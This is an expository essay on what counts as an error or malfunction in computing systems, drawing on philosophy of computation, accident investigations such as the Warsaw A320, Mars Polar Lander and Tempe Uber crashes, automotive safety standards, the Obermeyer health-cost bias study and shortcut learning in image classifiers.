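|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Let vehicles cross safely | The designer forgets pedestrians | None of the four |
| Functional specification | At least one light is always red | An engineer takes "cross safely" to mean only "avoid collisions", so lights stuck on red in both directions comply | Mistake |
| Design specification | The operations the system needs | The design omits what to do after a power cut | Failure |
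| Algorithm | The procedure, step by step | East turns green before North turns red | Failure |
| Program | The code and its machine translation | The programmer types "North" instead of "East" | Slip |
| Running machine | Circuits and lamps | A relay sticks and leaves a green lamp lit | Operational malfunction |

The taxonomy has no type for the designer's oversight because its hierarchy contains nothing above the designer's intention. Calling the oversight an error requires an outside standard, such as traffic law or the needs of pedestrians. The taxonomy is good for locating errors once you accept what the designer wanted, but not for finding out whether the designer wanted the right thing.

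It also assumes that somebody wrote the specification down. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, observes that a program malfunctions only when judged against a specification outside its code, and that large software systems rarely have a full one. In practice, people often decide first that some behaviour is a bug and write the missing requirement afterwards. Likewise, in Floridi and colleagues' imaginary version of Word, once somebody discovers the restarts, the makers repair the program, add the case to the requirements and write a test for it.

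### Kripke's calculator

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* that watching what a machine does is not enough to work out its function without a specification. He invented a function called quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If people have so far used a calculator to add only numbers below 57, its correct sums fit both addition and quaddition.

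| Numbers entered | Addition gives | Quaddition gives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every earlier result fits both functions. Suppose someone now enters 68 and 57. If the calculator shows 5, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. If it shows 125, it may be a working adding machine or a broken quadding machine. More tests would rule out this version of quaddition, but a machine only ever gives finitely many answers, so you can always define another function that matches them all and differs on the next.

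Opening the calculator doesn't settle the matter, because its parts can melt, slip or wear out, and you would have to know which of these events belong to its proper operation. Manganini reports Kripke's point that a programmer might deliberately use melting wires, so that a machine that malfunctions for one person "is behaving perfectly" for another. Manganini's own example is a phone designed to lose functions early so that its owner will buy another. The phone is working properly according to the manufacturer's intention, but the owner may reasonably disagree.

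Calling an output a malfunction therefore depends on what somebody intended the machine to do. Kripke's main argument goes further: no fact about a person, not even about her state of mind, determines whether she means addition or quaddition by the plus sign. Manganini argues that if Kripke is right, the designer's intention can't determine a machine's function either, because the designer has to express that intention in signs. For example, the traffic-light specification calls for red lights only if its author means red by the word "red".

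Her solution follows Kripke's own, which relies on agreement among speakers. She adopts a theory by Buda and Primiero in which a system is correct when the uses and demands of the people involved with it converge. Suppose a fault keeps both traffic lights red for a few extra seconds. Pedestrians begin to cross in the gap, the habit spreads, and the designer eventually writes the pause into the specification, so the former glitch is now a function.

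Engineers can say what "red" means without resolving Kripke's radical argument, and his point about machines doesn't depend on it. Convergence is also a risky standard for finding errors. If a shopkeeper, her customers and the till's maker were all content with a till set to 15 per cent, their uses would converge even though every receipt showed the wrong tax rate. The theory counts policymakers as users, so it can avoid this result by including the tax authority, but then whether the till is in error depends on who counts as a user. De Haas has since defended the older view, arguing in a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, that a program's function should reflect the effect its designer intended.

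Buda and colleagues add a definition that would make many failures harder to recognise. They say a system miscomputes in the practical sense only when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread through an email attachment disguised as a text file. It stole passwords and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The specification of the software that ran the virus had neither allowed nor excluded this use, so by their definition the software did not miscompute until its makers prohibited such uses. The definition may suit an account of how software changes, but people looking for a hidden failure need a standard they can apply before anyone has thought to forbid the use that causes it.

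### The specification of a learned model

People write at least part of the specification for an ordinary program. For a learned model, they write a training program and collect data, and the model's function emerges when the program runs on the data. Buda and colleagues conclude that the model has no functional specification of its own, so they treat the data, the training program and the finished model as one system. Gaps in the data or conflicting training settings are design errors in that system. The finished model can also make a prediction error, which is a wrong answer, or an error of justification, which is a right answer reached for a bad reason, such as recognising a wolf by the snow behind it.

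No design can remove every prediction error. Suppose a bank holds identical records on 100 loan applicants, of whom 70 will repay and 30 will not. A model that sees only these records cannot tell the applicants apart, so it does best by predicting that all will repay, which is wrong for 30 of them. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate, here 30 per cent, the Bayes error. Those 30 predictions are wrong even though nothing has broken, and no better model could avoid them without more information.

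To decide which of a model's other errors come from its design, we have to settle what the design requires. The training objective, the loss that training reduces, is the most exact candidate, but the till that learned its rate from receipts met its objective perfectly while using an illegal rate.

The training data were no better as a standard in that case. Training data also don't determine what a model should do with inputs they don't contain. If all the training examples are sums of numbers below 57, they fit addition and quaddition equally well. Engineers who saw the model answer 5 for 68 and 57 would say it had generalised badly, but only because they already had addition in mind.

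The designer's aim exists before training begins and can reveal mistakes in both the data and the objective, but it is vague. Buda and colleagues discuss a face recognition system that classifies people as male or female and labels a man with feminine features as female. The system has arguably done its job if the designer meant it to sort faces by their visible traits, but its answer is wrong if the designer meant it to identify the man's gender.

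For some systems, the aim has to include the expectations of users the designer never meets. An image generator typically produces different pictures from the same prompt, so there is no single correct picture. Its pictures must be judged partly by what the person who typed the prompt wanted.

Buda and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the designer's ideal through the real world and the training sample to the model's output, and the distance from the standard can grow at each link. Two engineers can therefore agree on all the facts about an output but disagree about whether it is an error, since they may be measuring it from different links. Buda and colleagues do not say which link to use when the standards conflict. For finding design errors, the designer's aim is the best place to start because it can expose bad data and a bad objective, although Robodebt shows that an aim can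 itself be unlawful.

### Unfair predictions as miscomputation

Manganini is mainly concerned with predictions that are unfair to some group of people. According to her thesis, computer scientists mostly attribute these to poor design choices, especially poor data, that went undetected during development. She argues that the people who use a system have to keep repairing it to meet their requirements, which differ, change and conflict, so the right design cannot make a model fair once and for all.

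One form of repair she proposes leaves the biased data and the trained model as they are, and corrects for the errors in the data when reasoning about a particular prediction. An invented medical example shows why this might help. Suppose that 10 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have a disease. A test never gives a false alarm, but it misses 5 per cent of the men who have the disease and 20 per cent of the women. The chance that a person with a negative result is nevertheless ill is:

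Men: 5 missed ÷ (5 missed + 900 healthy) = about 0.6 per cent

Women: 20 missed ÷ (20 missed + 900 healthy) = about 2.2 per cent

If a test misses a disease more often in women than in men, a model that treats every negative result alike will underestimate women's risk, even though it reads each record correctly. A doctor who knows how often the test misses the disease in each group can give a woman's negative result less weight without changing the record or retraining the model. But the doctor can learn those rates only from evidence other than the test, such as a more accurate examination of some of the same patients.

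Fairness and accuracy don't always go together. Buda and colleagues imagine a lender's system that refuses everyone, which treats all applicants alike but is useless. They also imagine a home insurer's system that charges more to people living near a volcano, which may be right about the risk but puts them at a systematic disadvantage. Manganini's approach allows someone to call the insurer's prices an error even if they match the risk exactly, because in her account correctness depends on more than accuracy.

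With this theory, it is again difficult to decide whose requirements count. An applicant who never touches a bank's software uses it only in the broad sense that a pedestrian uses a traffic light. If she doesn't count as a user, the bank, the developer and the regulator could converge on a system that unfairly refuses her, and the theory would give no grounds for calling the refusal wrong.

### Adversarial examples

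An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. Buda and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers altered an image of a panda too slightly for people to see, and a classifier that normally performed well labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Ordinary, unaltered photographs can cause equally strange errors because of their textures or lighting.

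A much simplified classifier shows how changes this small can have such a large effect. It takes the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "panda" and a total below zero means "gibbon". Suppose a picture of a panda scores 0.5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1:

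New total = 0.5 − (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) = −0.5

The classifier now answers "gibbon", and its arithmetic is correct throughout.

Such cases fit poorly into the scheme of dysfunction and misfunction. Every copy of the classifier gives the same wrong answer, so no copy dysfunctions. The error isn't a misfunction either, because naming the animal is the classifier's main job, not a side effect. Under the scheme, the only remaining option is to call the type badly designed, as Floridi and colleagues do with the pen that writes badly. Yet the engineers may have labelled every picture correctly and made no mistakes in the training program. Buda and colleagues correctly class the answer as a prediction error, but this doesn't explain what caused it.

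In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for why small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures slightly so that one classifier took them for something else, labelled each picture with that classifier's answer, and trained a new classifier on the result. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier still did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that classifiers pick up faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict what a picture shows.

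On this explanation, a classifier fooled by an altered picture of a panda is doing what its training rewarded, because it relies on patterns that were good evidence in the training pictures. It is working as designed by the standard of the training data, but its answer is still wrong because the picture shows a panda. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether scientists could reliably study such patterns or whether they are merely artefacts of how these networks process data. If the patterns are real regularities, a classifier that uses them might detect things that people miss. In either case, someone who only wants the animals named correctly will have to retrain or replace the classifier.

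## Accidents in which every part worked

Design errors can cause physical accidents as well as wrong answers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers often overlook such accidents because they confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it very probably does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause accidents.

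### Reliability and safety

A system can be reliable or safe without being both. A lift that often fails to move is unreliable but harmless, while train doors that open whenever the driver presses the button, even at full speed, are reliable but dangerous. Leveson writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A reliability specialist who quotes her in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* agrees, but still believes that the two are correlated. He is right about parts such as brake cables, which are dangerous when they snap.

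In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson argues that engineers could test older electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining accidents came from component failures, and she counts operator error as one of these. Nobody can exhaustively test a system that contains a lot of software, so more and more accidents come from unsafe interactions among components that all meet their requirements.

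Engineers traditionally analyze safety by looking for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the parts, ask how each might fail and work out what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. These methods can include design errors, since an analyst can write "software shuts down the engine too early" into a fault tree. But engineers usually judge whether the software might do that by checking it against its requirements, which may be wrong.

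Adding spare parts doesn't prevent these accidents either. Suppose a landing computer breaks down on one flight in 1,000, and engineers add a second, identical one. If the breakdowns are independent, both computers will fail on only one flight in a million. But if both follow a rule that is wrong for one landing in 10,000, they will both give the same wrong answer on that landing. The rule is therefore 100 times as likely to cause trouble as a double breakdown.

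Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP. It treats safety "as a control problem rather than a reliability problem", according to her book, quoted in *System safety* (2018). Engineers first state the constraints the whole system must obey, for example that an aircraft on the runway must be able to brake. They then ask what could break each constraint, whether or not any part has failed.

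### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing to remove the wings' remaining lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either at the wrong moment in flight is dangerous, so the aircraft's computers kept them locked until certain signals showed that it was on the ground. The table gives the conditions for unlocking them and the delays, taken from *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

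| Device | Condition for it to work | Time after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots | Fully raised after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed | Began to move after 12 seconds, full effect after 14 |
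| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 80 per cent of a calculated reference speed, or the crew has switched off the anti-skid system | About 13 seconds |

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and flew faster than normal to allow for it, as Lufthansa's manual permitted. They passed 50 feet at 159 knots, 29 knots above the reference speed for their weight. The tower had reported a wind from the right, so the pilot banked the aircraft slightly into it. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to a tailwind, which was about 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10.

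The aircraft was banked, so its right main gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The crew thought both gears were on the ground. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work and asked his colleague for help. The left gear registered contact 9 seconds after the right, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway.

Compressing a shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg, so the two main gears together had to carry about a fifth of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. At that speed the wings were still supporting too much of the weight. Raising the spoilers would have shifted it onto the wheels, but the spoilers could not rise until the wheels were carrying enough weight. Wheel speed was meant to be another way to trigger the spoilers, but the left wheels were not yet firmly down, and water on the runway probably made the tyres slide.

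The commission's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 79.2 to 37.0 metres per second over 1,275 metres:

Average deceleration = (79.2² − 37.0²) ÷ (2 × 1,275) = about 1.92 m/s²

Distance needed from the first contact, at 87.5 m/s = 87.5² ÷ (2 × 1.92) = about 1,990 metres

The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left when its right wheels touched down. If all the braking devices had started working then, it might have stopped with about 40 metres to spare. Instead, it left the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The pilot in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

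The Warsaw commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, although three of its four main tyres were well worn. It named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override, which the crew did not have.

The braking logic worked as specified. Its designers had used compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels as signs that the plane was on the runway, and for 9 seconds those signs were wrong. An override would have helped this crew, but another crew might use it by mistake in the air. Designers have to choose between these risks when they write the specification.

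### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was lost on arrival in December 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The board behind JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) had little doubt of this but could not exclude other causes, because the craft sent no data during its descent. The touchdown sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software would have stored this signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground, the first point at which it was allowed to. The system requirements had said not to use the sensor data above that height, but the board found that nobody had copied this rule into the software specification. The programmers tested the software against that specification, so their tests could not reveal the omission. A test of the unfolding legs might have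 revealed it, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and engineers did not repeat the test after fixing them. Before the landing, experts had listed the premature signal as a danger in a fault tree, but they dropped their concern after the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

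| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
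| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers.

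The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible. The designers had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

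After the second had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not programmed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. If braking had built up at the permitted rate for the last 1.2 seconds, it would have cut the car's speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, to about 35 mph. The bad predictions mattered more. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres away. If the software had predicted then that she would keep walking, it could have stopped the car in about 42 metres within the same limits, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

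The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. These were sensible reasons to switch off Volvo's system, but Uber did not fully replace its functions. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

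The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

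If people count as components, as they do in the older view that Leveson describes, then a component failed in Tempe, and arguably in Warsaw too. But the design still needs examining, because Uber had specified a safeguard that relied on operators staying attentive when they seldom had to act, which people are known to do badly. The board called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that seldom requires them to act.

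### Safety of the intended functionality

Carmakers have separate standards for hazards caused by failures and for hazards like those in Tempe. ISO 26262 covers what happens when a vehicle's electronics fail. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Driving safety forward*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, describes its subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults".

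The starting point is a functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means that the description of what the vehicle or one of its parts should do is incomplete or unsuitable, as when Uber didn't provide for jaywalkers. A performance insufficiency means that a part can't do its job well enough in some conditions, such as a camera that can't detect the road when it faces a low sun.

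An insufficiency may do no harm for years, because it needs a triggering condition to cause any. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes this as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction by the system and may lead to a hazardous event. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times with the same insufficiency.

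The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples here are invented.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian at a crosswalk in daylight, whom the car reliably detects | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody has tested but the car would pass safely |
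| **Hazardous** | Area 2: heavy snow, which the developers know will blind a sensor | Area 3: a mirrored lorry that the car would mistake for open road |

"Unknown" here means that the developers did not know a situation was hazardous for their system. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but Uber's developers evidently had not worked out what their software would do when someone crossed that way while pushing a bicycle.

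A manufacturer that follows the standard begins by describing the intended function and the harm it could do. Its engineers look for insufficiencies and for the conditions that could trigger them. When they find a hazardous combination, they can improve the sensors or software, or restrict where and when the function operates. They then test the change, and if it has worked, the scenario moves from Area 2 to Area 1.

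Area 3 is harder because engineers can't write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. They can only search for such scenarios, for example by driving in varied traffic or simulating many random combinations of road, weather and behaviour. When they discover a dangerous scenario, it moves into Area 2, where they can deal with it. According to ASAM, the manufacturer has to show that the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low". Miles driven without an accident are part of the evidence. The ISO standard also covers activities after release, including evaluating and resolving problems found on the road.

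The standard aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk", so people must still decide how much risk is reasonable. It doesn't cover deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, or established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods. It also doesn't guarantee that a search of Area 3 will find the scenarios that matter, since people who overlooked a scenario in the design may also overlook it in the search.

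A Waymo recall shows a scenario leaving Area 3 on public roads. In December 2025 the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus, which state laws forbid while children are getting on or off. No broken part was involved, and the remedy was new software. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The district could recognise the error because its buses had cameras and it could compare the recordings with a clear law.

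Learned components make specifications harder to write, because no engineer can list everything that makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers hardware and software faults, as well as output insufficiencies, where an AI component gives an inadequate answer without any fault. Developers have to derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and treat the datasets as part of the design, with requirements of their own. They then have to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component in use. Reviewers therefore examine the training data, but they still need some idea of what it should contain.

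### Accidents and the limits of knowledge

All these methods assume that engineers could find the error if they looked hard enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly, because small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody expected. *Beyond Normal Accidents* replies that this is too pessimistic, since redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also change the design so that the dangerous interaction can't happen.

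John Downer, another sociologist, has a different argument that this reply doesn't answer. In a 2011 article he described "epistemic accidents", which happen because an assumption behind a technology is false, although engineers had good reasons to believe it. He argued that engineers can't test an aircraft in every condition it will meet, so they rely on theories and on judgements about which tests resemble real use. No finite number of tests can prove all these theories and judgements correct. A complicated machine depends on many of them, so a few will probably be false, and some accidents will happen even if everybody does their job perfectly.

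Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 in flight over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a crack would open a small flap and let the air out before the crack could spread far, and had tested this by cutting into a pressurised fuselage. On the old aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up, and the metal tore past the points that should have stopped it. The tests had not reproduced these conditions. According to Downer, the engineers had followed the accepted understanding of metal fatigue, which was incomplete.

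He thinks such accidents are more likely in innovative designs, which depend on assumptions that have had less time to be proven wrong. Engineers can also learn from them, because a false assumption about fatigue affects every aircraft whose design relies on it until someone corrects it, whereas Perrow's accidents come from coincidences that may never recur.

One objection is that this excuses too much, since almost any company could say after an accident that it had relied on the best knowledge of the time. In the Aloha accident, some of the missing knowledge was available before the flight. Boeing had been warning airlines for years about the bonding in those joints, and a passenger said afterwards that she had noticed a crack as she boarded. The official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage.

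All this is compatible with Downer's claim that some accidents come from errors nobody could have known about. But his argument is about accidents in general, so an investigator can't use it to identify which ones are of this kind. To do that, the investigator has to ask whether anyone already had the missing knowledge or could have got it with reasonable effort.

By this test, Mars Polar Lander and the Tempe crash were not epistemic accidents. A test of the lander's legs had shown the false signals two weeks before engineers reviewed the software, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. The Tempe car's design left out the well-known fact that people cross the road outside crosswalks. Warsaw is less clear, because only an unusual combination of wind, water, speed and bank defeated the braking logic. But the physics was familiar and Airbus knew how much weight its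 shock absorbers needed, so somebody could have worked out beforehand what would happen if a fast aircraft came down on one wheel.

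## Learning systems that meet the wrong target

The designers of the Airbus at Warsaw used compressed shock absorbers as a sign that the aircraft had landed. People who build learning systems rely on similar signs when they choose labels and scoring rules. A model can score well and still be wrong if its labels record the wrong quantity, its right answers depend on a cue that later disappears, or its scoring rule rewards wrong answers.

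### Health spending in place of health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital.

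The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

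The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the scores with both costs and health.

The scores predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who checked the algorithm only against costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

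The health records, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

This happened because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, demands from work or childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how sick Black patients were.

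### The part of the error that validation misses

To separate the two sources of error, suppose we express a patient's need in dollars, as what her care would cost if she received all of it. Then:

Prediction − need = (prediction − cost) + (cost − need)

The first bracket is the prediction error against the proxy, and the second is the gap between the proxy and the need. Take an invented patient who needs care worth $10,000 but lives far from a clinic and receives only $8,000 worth. If the model predicts $8,100:

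8,100 − 10,000 = (8,100 − 8,000) + (8,000 − 10,000) = 100 − 2,000 = −1,900

Ordinary validation compares the predictions with the labels, which here are costs, so it measures only the $100. It can't measure the $2,000 because the label doesn't record the care she went without. If the developers improved the model until it predicted exactly $8,000, validation would show a perfect score, but the total error would grow from $1,900 to $2,000.

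More data of the same kind would not help. Estimating the gap between spending and need requires a measure of need that doesn't come from spending, which Obermeyer and colleagues got from medical records. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the bias, because the bias was in the label. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) use this case to argue that developers should model what causes the numbers in their data, including unrecorded causes such as access to care.

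### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

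| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed by a few percentage points on the usual measures of performance. But training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group that would automatically qualify for help.

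The study's larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation with the original algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which were not available in advance, it indicates the size of the disparity rather than the improvement a new label could achieve.

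The hospital's doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but their knowledge of the patients apparently did little to offset the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Cost was an understandable choice of label. Insurers already record it well, the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. The algorithm would have served its purpose if the hospital had wanted only to find expensive patients, but the hospital's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs.

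The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients had less access to doctors, the count may have understated their illness too, in which case the real gap was larger than the study found. The health systems also assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from extra nursing, which is not necessarily true. Choosing patients with a model that predicted illness perfectly would still depend on that assumption.

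The manufacturer repeated the comparison between scores and records of illness on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer changed only the model's label, replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

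### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A model can also learn a bad method from accurate labels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how careful examination showed that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the data but that the designers did not intend the model to use.

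Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a shortcut in a classifier that recognised horses. They had trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both the classifier and a neural network they trained for comparison did very well on the test pictures.

To find out how each model reached its answers, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the model's score for an answer, such as "horse", and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share of the score according to how much it contributed, until the whole score is divided among the pixels. If a picture scored 2.0 for "horse" and the pixels in one corner accounted for 1.5 of it, that corner would appear bright on a map of the shares.

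The neural network's maps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, but pictures of other things did not. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed because people don't usually look through a collection of that size.

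The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they changed only the tag.

The original test could not reveal the problem because its pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. A test of LeNet on digits from the same two groups of writers has a similar limitation. The classifier would probably do much worse on photographs from other sources.

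Checking maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps together. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups. In the first, the classifier relied on the horse and rider. In the second and third, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. In the fourth, it relied on hurdles and other signs of riding. The program also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked at its maps themselves. The network recognised aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

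The hurdles are a harder case than the tag because a hurdle, though not part of a horse, is reasonable evidence that one is nearby, and people use such evidence too. Whether relying on hurdles is an error depends on where people will use the classifier. Hurdles would help it identify horses at a showjumping event but not in a field. A relevance map can show which pixels affected the classification, but a person still has to judge whether those pixels should have affected it.

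### Shortcuts that other models inherit

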